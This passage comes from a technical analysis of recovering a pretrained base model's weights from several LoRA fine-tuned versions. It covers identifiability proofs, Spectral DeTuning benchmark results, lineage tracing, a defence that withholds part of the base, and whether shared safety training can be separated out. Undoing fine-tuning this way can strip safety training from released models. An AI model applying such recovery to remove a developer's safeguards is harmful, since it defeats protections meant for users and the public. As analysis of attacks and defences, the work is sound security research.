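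To prove that the third model rules out every other rival as well, we need a general argument. *Provable Meta-Learning with Low-Rank Adaptations*, by Block and colleagues, gives one for updates of the form UUᵀ. The paper studies how to train a base that adapts easily to new tasks, and it proves that three or more tasks determine the base if the columns of all the updates are linearly independent. LoRA updates BA are generally not symmetric, so the theorem doesn't cover them. The proof below covers them using elementary linear algebra, but it is an original derivation and not a published theorem.

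Let C_i be the column space of M_i, which contains every output the update can produce. The row space of M_i is the set of all mixtures of its rows, and the update ignores any input at right angles to it. Suppose that each M_i has rank exactly r, and that

- the three column spaces are jointly independent, meaning that vectors c₁, c₂ and c₃ from C₁, C₂ and C₃ can add up to zero only if all three are zero, and
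- any two of the row spaces have only the zero vector in common.

Now let D be a shift for which every M_i − D has rank at most r.

1. For any two models i and j, the difference M_i − M_j has rank 2r, and its column space is C_i + C_j, the set of all sums of a vector from C_i and one from C_j. To see this, write the updates as B_iA_i and B_jA_j. The difference is then the product of a matrix with 2r independent columns (those of B_i and −B_j) and one with 2r independent rows (those of A_i and A_j).
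2. The same difference equals (M_i − D) − (M_j − D). Both brackets have rank at most r, so together they can only just reach rank 2r. Their column spaces must therefore both lie inside C_i + C_j, with no room for any other direction.
3. Since D = M_i − (M_i − D), the columns of D also lie in C_i + C_j.
4. This holds for every pair, so each column of D lies in C₁ + C₂, in C₁ + C₃ and in C₂ + C₃. A vector in C₁ + C₂ has no part from C₃. Likewise, lying in the other two sums rules out any part from C₂ and from C₁. Joint independence makes these parts unique, so the column is zero, and D = 0.

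The theorem also holds with rows and columns exchanged. In that version, the row spaces must be jointly independent, while the column spaces only need to be disjoint in pairs, apart from zero. When there are more than three models, the base is still determined if some three of them meet the conditions.

The proof needs the exact rank of each update, because the base is no longer unique if the limit is set too high. If the updates have rank 63 and we allow 64, we can add any rank-one matrix to the base and subtract it from every update without exceeding the limit, however many models there are. Horwitz and colleagues find the ranks from the differences between models. The rank of X_i − X_j is at most r_i + r_j, where r_i is the rank of M_i, and it equals that sum under the conditions of the theorem. Three models therefore give three equations for three ranks. If the differences have ranks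 40, 72 and 96, for example, the updates have ranks 8, 32 and 64.

The true base is also the one that gives the three updates the smallest total rank, a description that does not mention r. Subtracting any proposed base from the three models leaves three updates, and the ranks of any two add up to at least the rank of their difference. Adding the inequalities for the three pairs shows that no proposed base gives a smaller total than the true base. A proposed base that equals this total must give the same three ranks, and steps 2 to 4 then show that it is the true base. In the 3 by 3 example, the total is three for the true base and five for diag(1, 1, 0).

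Averaging the models gives the base W plus an error equal to the average of their updates. Block and colleagues prove that this error has rank rT for T independent updates of rank r. The error may get smaller as the updates partly cancel, but its rank grows with each model added.

Even when the data determine a unique base, it may be hard to find. Block and colleagues show that for two tasks a suitable local search always reaches a perfect fit, but that fit may not be the true base. For three or more tasks the perfect fit is unique, but they found cases where a search can get stuck in a false minimum. They had to look for these cases deliberately, and ordinary gradient descent almost never ran into them in their simulations. Three is therefore the minimum number of tasks needed for the data to determine the base, but it does not guarantee that a search will find it. The experiments in the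 next section used between five and twelve models.

Once W is known, subtraction gives each update M_i, but not its LoRA factors B_i and A_i. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) points out an exception for rank one, where the two factors are fixed up to scale and sign. Even then, the factors need not have a clear meaning, because a single direction has to encode everything learned in fine-tuning and so responds to a mixture of unrelated things.

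### Which updates are diverse enough

If the entries of B_i and A_i are independent random numbers from a continuous distribution, their columns and rows are as independent as the size of the matrix permits. The theorem then holds with probability one whenever

3r ≤ max(d, k) and 2r ≤ min(d, k).

For d = k = 4,096 and r = 64, this requires 3r = 192 and 2r = 128 to be at most 4,096, and both are far below it. The largest rank allowed for a matrix of this size is 1,365. For a 1,024 by 4,096 matrix, the limit is 512, because the column spaces of two updates must fit into 1,024 dimensions without overlapping.

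Three models may not be enough if the rank of the updates is too high relative to the size of the matrix. For example, suppose the base is a 2 by 2 matrix of zeros and the three rank-one updates are a matrix with a 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere, a matrix with a 1 in the bottom right corner and zeros elsewhere, and a matrix of four ones. The matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) is also a possible base, because subtracting it from each model leaves a rank-one matrix. A fourth model would make the number of equations equal to the number of unknown entries, but for four random updates the equations generally have two solutions, the true base and one other, so a fifth model is needed to tell them apart.

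If the updates can have full rank, any matrix could be the base, because the difference between two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices always has rank at most 4,096. Thousands more models would not change this. If the updates have rank 4,095, each model provides only one equation, det(X_i − W) = 0, for the 16.8 million unknown entries of W. Whether the theorem applies to a developer's safety training therefore depends on the rank of those updates, which a later section examines.

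Low rank is also not enough to determine the base if the updates resemble each other. He and colleagues assume that the participants who can usefully cooperate have nearly the same row space. If the row spaces are exactly the same, every update has the form B_iA with the same A. For any matrix C with d rows and r columns, we can then add CA to the base and subtract it from every update without changing the trained models. The new updates, (B_i − C)A, still have rank at most r. At least dr numbers in the base therefore stay undetermined, which is 262,144 for d = 4,096 and r = 64. For example, if training only ever changes the first column of a matrix, we cannot recover the base's first column from any number of trained models.

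He and colleagues call the base and updates "clearly non-identifiable" when one knows only that the updates have low rank. This is correct, since low rank alone allows the updates to share a row space. The base and updates become identifiable if the updates are also assumed to be diverse. An outsider who wants to use the three-model theorem therefore has to know whether the models meet that assumption. The rank of the difference between two updates gives a partial check. If two updates of rank at most 64 have a difference of rank 128, their row spaces don't overlap, and neither do their column spaces. If the difference has a lower rank, either the row or column spaces overlap or at least one update has rank below 64.

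Updates can overlap by design, as they do in the watermarked copies of Liu and colleagues. Each licensee has a code with several positions, and the vendor trains one small update for every possible symbol in every position. A licensee's copy contains the sum of the updates for its code. Two licensees with the same symbol in some position therefore share part of their updates, and their column spaces overlap. Liu and colleagues illustrate their codes with eight positions and six symbols. If the symbols were drawn uniformly at random, the chance that three codes all differ from each other in every position would be less than 1 per cent. The theorem gives no guarantee for any other triple. Any part that all the copies share belongs to their branch point, a problem discussed in a later section.

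### Finding unchanged weights by agreement

If updates are sparse, recovering the base only requires comparing the models' values at each position, with no matrix algebra. Suppose three models have the values 0.31, 0.31 and 0.35 at the same position. If at most one changed this weight in training, the base value must be 0.31. With only two models, whose values were 0.31 and 0.35, we couldn't tell which had changed it. In general, the models determine a base weight if at least two left it exactly unchanged and no two changed it to the same new value, because the base value is then the only one that occurs more than once.

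The sets of changed weights must therefore differ between models. If every model changes the same tenth of the weights, the base values of that tenth stay unknown no matter how many models are available, even though the updates are very sparse. This is analogous to the case where the updates share a row space.

Fine-tuning left 81 per cent of the embedding table unchanged in the decision model from the first section, but only 6 or 7 per cent of the sampled layers. If three models each kept a random 81 per cent of the base weights, at least two would agree on the base value at 91 per cent of positions. If each kept only 7 per cent, that would happen at 1.4 per cent of positions. Real changes are unlikely to be random, since models trained on similar data will tend to change the embeddings of the same tokens, so the true figures would probably be lower.

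Rounding can cause false agreement. Weights in low precision can take only certain values, so training may move a weight up to the same next value in two models. If that weight stayed unchanged in a third model, the majority value would be wrong. An outsider can guard against this by requiring more than two models to agree, but will then recover fewer weights.

Agreement between models is most reliable for whole layers. Horwitz and colleagues note that a layer nobody fine-tuned is identical in all the models, while the fine-tuned layers vary. Comparing the models therefore shows which matrices still need the low-rank argument. Within those matrices, agreement usually helps little, because a typical LoRA update changes nearly every entry.

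### The assumption that all models use the same coordinates

Both arguments compare the models entry by entry, which makes sense only if the seventh row of a matrix has the same function in every model. Training from a common checkpoint normally preserves this order, since it adjusts each unit's weights but doesn't reorder the units. Someone who publishes a model can still reorder the units after training.

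Swapping internal units, as in the first section, leaves the network's answers unchanged but changes its matrices. If P is the matrix that reorders the units, the published matrix for their incoming weights is P(W + M_i), and its difference from the base is

P(W + M_i) − W = (P − I)W + PM_i,

where I is the identity matrix. The term PM_i still has rank r. The rank of P − I is the number of units minus the number of cycles, the groups of units that exchange places among themselves (a unit that stays where it is counts as a group of its own). A single swap has rank one, so it raises the rank of the apparent update by at most one. But a random reordering of 4,096 units has only about nine cycles on average, which gives P − I a rank of about 4,087. If W is a square matrix of full rank, (P − I)W has the same rank. An update that really had rank 64 then looks almost full-rank, and the rank condition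 excludes next to nothing.

Other rearrangements mix units instead of reordering them. In attention, the part of the network that passes information between tokens, one matrix extracts a short list of numbers from each token and another turns a weighted sum of these lists into the output. Because there is no nonlinear step between the two matrices, we can multiply the first by any invertible matrix G and the second by the inverse of G without changing the output. The two matrices are published separately, so this changes the published weights. LoRA factors have the same freedom, but it doesn't affect the theorem because the product BA, and therefore the published matrix, stays the same.

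Earlier methods for combining LoRA models make the same assumption, according to He and colleagues, because they require all updates to refer to the same base in the same parameterisation. Horwitz and colleagues tested what happens when the base differs by adding a model derived from Stable Diffusion 1.4 to a set derived from version 1.5 of the same image generator. The added model's difference from each of the others had full rank, while the others differed from each other by low-rank matrices, so it was easy to find and remove. This test could also wrongly reject a model from the right base if its units had been thoroughly reordered, because its difference from the others would be nearly full-rank too.

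A developer could reorder the units of each published model differently without affecting its performance. This would break the theorem's assumption, but the base might still be recoverable. Fine-tuning often changes weights only slightly, so each row would still closely resemble its counterpart in the other models, and matching similar rows could restore the common order. Mixing with an arbitrary G would remove this row-by-row resemblance. The products of the paired attention matrices could still be compared across models, but each product determines its two factors only up to G, so recovering the base product would not recover the base matrices in their original coordinates.

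## Recovering the base in experiments on LoRA models

Horwitz and colleagues were the first to demonstrate that an outsider can recover a base model in practice. They presented their method, Spectral DeTuning, at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024. It treats each weight matrix separately and does not require training data or running the model.

### How the search works

For n models X₁, …, Xₙ with merged LoRA updates, the method looks for a base W and updates M₁, …, Mₙ that

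minimise ‖X₁ − W − M₁‖² + … + ‖Xₙ − W − Mₙ‖² subject to rank(M_i) ≤ r for every i,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. If every model is exactly the base plus an update of rank at most r, the true base brings this sum to zero. With three or more sufficiently diverse models, no other base does.

Solving for the base and all the updates at once is hard, but either is easy to find given the other. Given W, the best M_i consists of the r leading pieces of the singular value decomposition of X_i − W, since no other matrix of rank r is closer to X_i − W. Given the updates, the best W is the average of the matrices X_i − M_i. Spectral DeTuning first estimates W as the plain average of the models, then alternates between these two steps, neither of which can increase the sum.

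Let R_i be the remainder, the part of X_i − W that the r leading pieces leave out. Since X_i − M_i = W + R_i, each round adds the average remainder to the estimate. In the three-model example from the previous section, the true base is zero and each update has a single 1 at a different place on the diagonal. The first estimate is the average of the models, diag(1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Subtracting it from the first model gives diag(2/3, −1/3, −1/3). The leading piece is the 2/3, so the remainder is diag(0, −1/3, −1/3). The three remainders average to −2/9 in each diagonal position, so the new estimate is diag(1/9, 1/9, 1/9), and the one after that is diag(1/27, 1/27, 1/27). With n updates of this kind, each round divides the error by n.

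Real updates are less tidy, and the problem is not convex, because the average of two permitted solutions may not be permitted. For example, diag(1, 0) and diag(0, 1) both have rank one, but their average has rank two. The search can therefore in principle stop when the fit is still imperfect but neither step improves it. Block and colleagues found similar false minima in a related problem.

Horwitz and colleagues found that high ranks made the search slow and inaccurate, so they allow only rank one at first and raise the limit whenever progress stalls. Suppose, for example, that five models each have an update with one piece of size 1 and one of size 0.1, all at right angles to each other. The average of the models contains every piece at a fifth of its size. Subtracting it from the first model leaves that model's own pieces at 0.8 and 0.08, and the large pieces of the other four at 0.2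 each. Truncating to rank two would keep the 0.8 piece and wrongly keep one of the 0.2 pieces, which belongs to another model. Truncating to rank one keeps only the 0.8 piece. After that round, the other models' large pieces have shrunk to 0.04, below the first model's own 0.08 piece, so truncating to rank two now keeps the right pieces.

*Non-convex Robust PCA* (Netrapalli, Niranjan and colleagues, 2014) gives the same reason for raising the rank in stages when splitting one matrix into a low-rank part and a sparse part. It proves that its staged method finds the true split if the low-rank part is incoherent and the other part is sparse enough. The proof doesn't apply to Spectral DeTuning, where the evidence for the schedule is experimental.

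### How close the recovered weights came

To test the method, Horwitz and colleagues built a benchmark, LoWRA Bench, from three public base models: a vision transformer that classifies images, the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the language model Mistral-7B. It has four sets of 15 LoRA models, with one set each for the vision transformer and Stable Diffusion and two for Mistral, one from supervised fine-tuning and one from preference training with DPO. Each vision model was trained on a different image dataset. The Stable Diffusion models came from Civitai, a public marketplace, and were made by users to produce particular styles and subjects. Each Mistral model was trained on a different random 80 per cent of the same data. The researchers averaged every main result over ten random subsets of models.

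The error score is the base-10 logarithm of each recovered matrix's mean squared error, averaged over the layers. A score of −16 means a typical error of about 10⁻⁸ per weight. The table compares Spectral DeTuning with two simple guesses at the base: one of the fine-tuned models, or the average of them all.

| Models | Number used | Rank | One fine-tuned model | Plain average | Spectral DeTuning |
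|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | 5 | 16 | −4.6 | −5.2 | −15.9 |
| Stable Diffusion | 5 | 32 | −6.9 | −7.5 | −17.8 |
| Mistral-7B, supervised | 12 | 64 | −8.7 | −9.3 | −16.5 |
| Mistral-7B, preference-trained | 8 | 64 | −9.9 | −10.8 | −22.1 |
| Stable Diffusion, mixed ranks | 6 | 8 to 100 | −5.9 | −7.0 | −14.5 |

For the vision transformer, the squared error fell by more than ten orders of magnitude compared with averaging. The rank schedule helped considerably. Horwitz and colleagues report that on Stable Diffusion, 98.1 per cent of layers reached −16 or better with it, and 39.5 per cent without it.

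Averaging logarithms makes the results look more uniform than they are. In one Stable Diffusion run, the score was −17.6 for the method and −7.4 for plain averaging, but the ordinary mean squared error differed only by a factor of 45, because a few layers had converged badly. Horwitz and colleagues chose the logarithm so that such layers would not dominate the score, but it can also hide them. If nine layers out of ten reach −18 and one stays at −7, the score is still −16.9.

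The results of plain averaging also indicate how similar the updates were. If n updates are equal in size and at right angles to each other, averaging divides the squared error by n. Averaging five models should then improve the score by 0.7, and the vision and Stable Diffusion models come close, at 0.6. Averaging twelve should improve it by 1.1, but the supervised Mistral models gain only 0.6. Their updates evidently pointed partly in the same direction, as you'd expect when any two models shared most of their training data. The method still found the base, so the updates can't have all shared an identical part.

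The preference-trained row is harder to interpret. According to Horwitz and colleagues, each preference-trained model started from one of the supervised models. Their squared distance from the base is about 17 times smaller than that of the supervised models, although further training would be expected to increase it. This may be because the experiment measured only the update from preference training. In that case, the row shows recovery from one light stage of training, not from two in succession.

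### Whether the old behaviour returned

Error scores are not comparable between the sets, because training moved the weights by very different amounts. A typical weight changed by about 0.005 in the vision transformer and by about 0.00001 in the preference-trained Mistral models. The plain average of the Mistral models therefore has a much lower error score (−10.8) than the plain average of the vision models, even though the Mistral average recovers almost nothing. Horwitz and colleagues note that the Mistral set reached the lowest weight error but returned to the base model's behaviour only with eight models.

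They measured behaviour separately for each type of model:

- For the vision transformer, they compared internal activations on 5,000 images. The cosine distance from the true base was 0.1 for a fine-tuned model, 0.05 for the average and 0.000001 for the recovered model.
- For Stable Diffusion, they generated images from 100 captions and used LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look. The distance fell from 0.51 for a fine-tuned model to 0.009.
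- For Mistral, they let the true and recovered bases continue 100 prompts and compared the meaning of the texts with a separate embedding model. The logarithm of the distance fell from −3.1 to −14.7 for the preference-trained models, and from −1.0 to −9.3 for the supervised ones.

The last figure has a standard deviation of 6.9 over the ten subsets, so recovering the supervised models' earlier behaviour probably worked much better with some subsets than with others. Comparing generated text is also a sensitive test, because a language model chooses one token at a time, and a tiny error that changes one choice can change everything after it. Horwitz and colleagues print the results for ten randomly chosen prompts with the preference-trained models. In eight, the recovered model and the true base agree almost word for word. In one, they diverge midway, after naming the same actor, and in another,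 about the planets, they differ from the start.

None of these tests measured whether a recovered model refused harmful requests. The Mistral prompts were ordinary questions about cactus soil or building a cabin. A model whose weights match the base to many decimal places should behave like the base on harmful requests too, but the match doesn't show how much safety the fine-tuning had added.

Someone without access to the true base can't calculate the weight error or the distance in behaviour, but can measure how well the estimate fits the models. In a Stable Diffusion run, this fit tracked the true error with a correlation of 0.994. The correlation can only be trusted when there are enough models, because with two, as the previous section showed, wrong bases also fit perfectly.

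### Why the experiments used more than three models

In theory, three diverse models are enough, but the main experiments used between five and twelve. An additional test on the vision transformer suggests that recovery is difficult because the search is hard, not because the models provide too little information. With five models, the error was −15.6 at rank 8 and −13.5 at rank 16, but only −4.8 at rank 32, no better than plain averaging at rank 16. (A second table with the same label gives −9.6 at rank 32, still far worse than at lower ranks.) The matrices in this model have 768 rows and columns, so three random updates determine the base up to rank 256, and the method failed at rank 32 even though the answer was almost certainly unique.

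Using more models helps the search. In the diagonal example, each round divides the error by the number of models, so twelve converge faster than three. The first average also contains less of each update, which makes it easier to tell a model's own small pieces from the large pieces of the others. Similar updates make the search harder. Two updates that share no exact direction can still be so nearly parallel that separating them takes many rounds, which may be why the supervised Mistral experiment needed the most models. Horwitz and colleagues expect that further constraints will let later methods use fewer models.

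### Finding ranks and relatives from differences

The search needs to know the rank of each update, which an outsider usually doesn't. The previous section worked out three ranks from the differences between three models. For any number of models, Horwitz and colleagues look for the ranks with the smallest total that satisfy

r_i + r_j ≥ rank(X_i − X_j) for every pair,

with each rank at least one. Six models give fifteen such inequalities for six unknowns. Because of numerical error, the singular values of a difference never drop to exactly zero, so the researchers count the values before the point where one is many times larger than the next. They tried this on hundreds of combinations of adapters and got every rank right. Overlapping updates would have made some estimates too low, so the perfect result is also evidence that these updates were diverse.

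As in the Stable Diffusion 1.4 example in the previous section, a full-rank difference shows that a model came from another base. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen, 2024) extends this idea to whole collections of models with a method called MoTHer. For LoRA models, the distance between two models is the highest rank of their difference in any layer. For fully fine-tuned models, it is the ordinary distance between their weights, which in a family of 21 models correlated at 0.99 with the number of training steps separating them in the family tree. Distance alone can't distinguish parent from child, so MoTHer also relies on extreme weights becoming more common during pretraining and rarer during fine-tuning.

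Comparing weights fails if someone has reordered a model's units. *Origin Tracer* (Liang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by comparing what the layers compute. When the input is a single token, attention's output depends only on that token and the product of two weight matrices. Reordering doesn't change this product, so if the claimed base is the real one, the difference between the two models' products still has low rank. Liang and colleagues tested the method on 31 open models. It requires access to the suspected base, so it can confirm that base but can't reconstruct a missing one. It also assumes that fine-tuning changed only the attention matrices.

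Some information about a model's origins is available even without its weights. In *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026) use only the probabilities that models assign to texts. Their method relies on the fact that a model fine-tuned from a parent inherits the parent's improved fit to the parent's training data. They identified the correct parent 74 per cent of the time, compared with about one time in six by guessing. However, they had to know the original base and all the tasks used in training, and they tested with the training examples themselves.

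### A defence that withholds part of the base

In 2024, Horwitz and colleagues knew of no defence against recovering the base. *LoREnc* (Ahn, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) proposes one for companies that install models on customers' devices. The company takes the singular value decomposition of the base's weights W, removes the few largest components (together called L), and delivers only W − L. It adds L to each adapter, then removes the largest components of the result and stores them in secure hardware as a key. Users need the key to get the full fine-tuned model, and without it the output is meaningless.

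Ahn and colleagues ran Spectral DeTuning against this scheme with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and adapters from LoWRA Bench. The error stayed high however many adapters the attack used, whereas two simpler ways of choosing the key gave poor protection. L is probably much larger than any fine-tuning update, which would explain the high error. The key would then contain nearly all of L, leaving the unprotected part of model i as roughly W − L + M_i. Because these models share W − L, more adapters can only improve the attack's estimate of that matrix, which is not the base.

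The defence depends on never releasing the complete weights, so it can't help a developer who publishes ordinary merged models. It also protects less well against restoring behaviour than against recovering weights. Removing L lowered a score for how well images match their captions from 0.267 to 0.118. Fine-tuning the damaged model on 100,000 examples raised the score to 0.231, recovering about three quarters of the drop, though Ahn and colleagues describe the result as far below the original.

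### How far the results reach

All the bases in the benchmark were already public, so Horwitz and colleagues could check their answers, but they did not expose any developer's secret weights. Every model in the benchmark was also LoRA-trained, so the assumption of low rank was true by design. The researchers describe recovery from fully fine-tuned models as the most general and probably the hardest case, and leave it open. MoTHer works on such models, but it recovers only their family tree. A later section covers whether full fine-tuning produces updates of low enough rank.

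Rounding could be another obstacle. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format for storing weights, the possible values near 0.01 are about 0.00006 apart. Preference training moved a typical Mistral weight by only 0.00001. If a developer merged such an update and stored the result in bfloat16, most weights near 0.01 would round back to their base values and a few would move by a full step. The difference from the base would then be sparse and no longer have rank 64, so an outsider might do better by looking for weights on which the models agree.

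The method also needs several siblings, which are models fine-tuned separately from the same base. Marketplaces offer many for popular image generators, but siblings of a safety-trained language model are harder to find. Horwitz and colleagues pointed to Llama 2 and the Code Llama models as a family with several published versions, but they knew of no such family whose developer had used LoRA for alignment.

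## Why safety training shared by every model cannot be told from the base

Suppose a developer gives a pretrained model its safety training and then fine-tunes the result into several versions, such as one for coding and one for medical questions. Write W for the pretrained weights, S for the change from safety training, and N_i for the later changes to version i. Relative to the pretrained model, each version has the update M_i = S + N_i, so its published weights are

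X_i = W + (S + N_i) = (W + S) + N_i.

The base is the pretrained model in the first grouping and the safety-trained model in the second. Both groupings give the same numbers, so an outsider who sees only the X_i has no evidence for choosing the first over the second.

### Why the lowest-rank explanation keeps the safety training

The recovery methods choose the base that leaves updates with the smallest total rank, which favours W + S over W. If S and N_i both have rank 64 and share no directions, the update from W is S + N_i, with rank 128, while the update from W + S is N_i, with rank 64. When the N_i of three versions meet the conditions of the three-model theorem, the only base with the smallest total rank is W + S, the safety-trained model.

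A four-by-four version of the earlier diagonal example illustrates this. Let W be zero, let S have a single 1 in the last diagonal position, and let N_i have a single 1 in diagonal position i. The three models are then diag(1, 0, 0, 1), diag(0, 1, 0, 1) and diag(0, 0, 1, 1). Spectral DeTuning, the search method of Horwitz and colleagues, starts from their average, diag(1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1). Further rounds shrink the first three entries towards zero, as before. The fourth entry never changes, because it is 1 in all three models and so leaves no remainder. The search ends at diag(0, 0, 0, 1), which is W + S and fits the models perfectly.

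The argument holds for S of any size or rank. Even if the safety training changed every weight a great deal, it would still end up in the recovered base. Adding more versions doesn't help, since each contains the same S.

Learning from the developer that the total updates have rank 128 would not help either. For any matrix D of rank at most 64, taking W + S − D as the base leaves the updates N_i + D, whose rank is at most 128. The pretrained model is the case D = S, but every base in this family satisfies the rank limit, and the family has 520,192 free parameters.

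If only some versions received S, the result depends on which three models the outsider has. Suppose S has rank 32 and each N_i has rank 64, with no overlaps, and that versions 1 and 2 received S while version 3 branched off earlier. The difference between versions 1 and 2 has rank 128, and each differs from version 3 by a matrix of rank 160. Solving for the three update ranks gives 64, 64 and 96. The explanation with the smallest total rank is therefore that the base is W + S and version 3 has the update N₃ − S, as if someone had removed the safety training from it. The true history has ranks 96, 96 and 64, which add up to more. Three models determine the point where their training histories meet, which here is W + S. If a fourth model also branched off at W, the outsider could recover the pretrained weights W from models 1, 3 and 4, whose histories meet there.

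### Which checkpoint the Mistral experiment recovered

The preference-trained Mistral models show why the branch point matters. In their appendix, Horwitz and colleagues name the pretrained model, Mistral-7B-v0.1, as the source. Each preference-trained model continued from its own supervised model, so on this description the fifteen branch from the pretrained model and share no post-training stage. Supervised training and preference training therefore both belong to N_i, and a successful recovery undoes both.

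The public description of the benchmark data, Hugging Face's *LoWRA-Bench*, also gives Mistral-7B-v0.1 as the source and defines every model as the source weights plus a single adapter (a pair of LoRA factors). This doesn't explain why the preference-trained models are closer to the source than the supervised ones. The experiment may have measured only the update from preference training, a possibility raised in the previous section, or the source weights might already include supervised training. The second explanation is harder to reconcile with fifteen separate supervised models, because the dataset stores only one source matrix per layer.

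Running the supervised stage once and branching afterwards would have taken less compute, but the same method would then have recovered the supervised model instead of the base. The weight error, measured against the supervised model, would have been just as small. A low error therefore means little unless one knows which checkpoint it was measured against.

### Separating the shared and individual parts of known updates

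If the pretrained weights are public, subtraction gives every M_i, and it becomes possible to ask whether S can be separated from the N_i. Statisticians have a theory for similar problems, which they developed for data such as several kinds of genetic measurement on the same patients. Lock and colleagues proposed Joint and Individual Variation Explained (JIVE) in 2013. It writes each data matrix as

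A_k = J_k + I_k + noise,

where the joint parts J_k all have the same row space and the individual parts I_k do not. The joint parts need not be equal. Each matrix can use the shared directions with its own coefficients, so an identical S in every update is a special case.

The original JIVE algorithm was iterative, and its result did not always satisfy its own definitions. Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2017), in *Angle-based joint and individual variation explained*, replaced it with three steps:

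1. Find a low-rank approximation of each matrix and keep only its row space.
2. Compare these spaces and select the directions that lie in all of them, up to an error that depends on the noise.
3. Project each matrix onto the selected directions to get its joint part. The rest of the low-rank signal is the individual part.

The second step uses only directions, so a matrix with large entries counts no more than one with small entries. Feng and colleagues tested this on two simulated matrices, one with 100 rows and one with 10,000, whose values differed by almost four orders of magnitude. The individual row spaces were only 45 degrees apart. The original JIVE failed on this example, but the angle-based method separated the parts and ran about eleven times faster.

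They also prove that, without noise, the split is unique if the joint row space lies inside the row space of every A_k, every individual row space is at right angles to it, and no direction lies in all the individual row spaces. *Personalized PCA*, by Shi and Al Kontar (2022), applies the same idea to data on many separate devices, which exchange only their estimates of the shared directions. *Triple Component Matrix Factorization*, by Shi, Fattahi and Al Kontar (2024), adds a sparse third part, such as large errors in a few entries. Its method alternates between removing the largest leftover entries and splitting the remainder into shared and individual parts. Recovery then also requires the sparsity and incoherence conditions from the theory of low-rank plus sparse decomposition.

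Shi and colleagues show that any model of this form can be rewritten to satisfy the right-angle requirement, so the requirement is not a strong assumption about training. If an individual part points partly along a shared direction, the rewriting moves that portion into the joint part. This changes what "joint" means, however. Let R be the row space of S, and suppose that R contains all the directions common to the updates. The joint part of version k is then S plus whatever part of N_k acts on inputs in R. If medical fine-tuning changed the response to some of the same inputs as safety training, the joint part contains both changes, so the split is unique but need not recover S.

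### How different the individual parts must be

Requiring the joint and individual parts to be at right angles is not enough to make the split unique. For example, two updates may both have the plane spanned by (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) as their row space. Both updates then contain both directions, so both directions are shared. Labeling the first direction shared and the second individual would still meet the right-angle requirement, as would swapping the labels or rotating both directions together within the plane.

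Uniqueness therefore requires misalignment, meaning that the individual subspaces have no direction in common. Yang and Ma (2025), in *Estimating shared subspace with AJIVE*, measure this with projections. Let P_k be the matrix that leaves every vector in the k-th individual subspace unchanged and sends every vector at right angles to it to zero. The K subspaces are θ-misaligned if

largest eigenvalue of (P₁ + … + P_K)/K ≤ 1 − θ.

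If a direction lies in all K subspaces, every projection leaves it unchanged, and so does their average. The average then has eigenvalue 1, which forces θ to be zero. At the other extreme, when the subspaces are orthogonal to one another, the largest eigenvalue of the average is 1/K, so θ can be as large as 1 − 1/K.

For two lines at an angle φ, the largest eigenvalue is (1 + cos φ)/2, so the largest possible θ is (1 − cos φ)/2. The bound is 0.5 at 90 degrees, 0.15 at 45 degrees and 0.008 at 10 degrees. At 10 degrees the split is unique in theory, but a little noise can make the two lines look like one shared direction.

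Suppose three individual subspaces are lines, two of them identical and the third at right angles to them. The identical pair gives an eigenvalue of 2/3, so θ is 1/3. The split is therefore still unique when two of the three models share a direction, but not when all three do. Likewise, two nearly parallel updates among many varied ones do little harm.

The condition applies only to the individual parts, N_i. A developer who knows the base can check how much of the safety training several versions share. An outsider who doesn't know the base can recover W + S more easily when the N_i are misaligned, but still can't separate the base, W, from the shared safety training, S.

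### What additional models can and cannot improve

Stacking all the updates side by side and taking the leading directions of the combined matrix can fail to find the shared directions, even without noise. Yang and Ma give a three-dimensional example in which two matrices share the output direction (1, 0, 0) and have individual directions, (0, 1, −1) and (0, 1, 1), at right angles to each other. With the individual parts scaled by 0.1, the leading direction of the stacked matrix misses the shared one by nearly 6 degrees. The error comes from correlations between the coefficients of the shared and individual parts. The angle-based method discards these coefficients in its first step and finds the shared direction exactly.

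With noise, the benefit of more matrices has a limit. Let h be the size of the noise relative to the weakest part of the signal. For a small number of shared directions and matrices of similar size, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the error bound of Yang and Ma is roughly

h/√K + h²/θ

once Kθ is at least 1. The first term shrinks as the number of matrices K grows, but the second does not. With h = 0.1 and θ = 0.5, the terms are 0.05 and 0.02 for four matrices, 0.02 and 0.02 for twenty-five, and 0.01 and 0.02 for a hundred. Most of the gain has then gone by the twenty-fifth matrix. Yang and Ma find the same limit in simulations, and they prove that it remains for a related method that receives extra information about the answer.

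The limit arises in the first step, which estimates each matrix's subspace separately. Noise distorts every estimate slightly, and averaging doesn't remove the systematic part of the distortion. For published weights, rounding is one source of this noise. If the rounding error is large compared with the weakest directions of an update, collecting more versions may not make up for it.

He et al. study something closer to the outsider's problem, because they observe only finished weights and don't know the base. They stack the differences between all pairs of models, which removes W and S together. Most participants' updates have nearly the same row space, but those of a minority of "contaminated" participants do not. The stacked matrix is therefore the sum of a low-rank part with the shared row space and a part that is non-zero only for pairs involving a contaminated participant.

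This split is not unique. Suppose the shared row space consists of multiples of (1, 0), and a difference involving a contaminated participant has the row (3, 5). The 5 must come from contamination, but the 3 could belong to either part or be divided between them. The tangent-space condition of Chandrasekaran and colleagues fails if even one participant is contaminated. The data do determine the shared row space, provided the shared pattern is spread over enough pairs. Projecting the differences onto this space and onto its complement then gives two unique pieces, which are (3, 0) and (0, 5) in the example.

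A theorem by He and colleagues shows that the error in the shared row space falls in proportion to 1/√K as the number of participants, K, grows. The theorem assumes that the error in each participant's weights also shrinks as K grows, so the term that would otherwise remain shrinks too. The result is therefore compatible with the limit that Yang and Ma found.

### Whether real fine-tuned models are diverse enough

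A formula sharpens the earlier comparison of single models with their plain average in the benchmark of Horwitz and colleagues. If n updates have equal size and an average cosine similarity c (1 for identical updates, 0 for updates at right angles), averaging them multiplies their squared size by

1/n + (1 − 1/n)c.

Calculated from the published errors, c is about 0.17 for the supervised Mistral models, between 0.05 and 0.06 for the vision transformer and Stable Diffusion models, and about 0.02 for the preference-trained Mistral models. These are only estimates because the published errors are averages of logarithms over layers.

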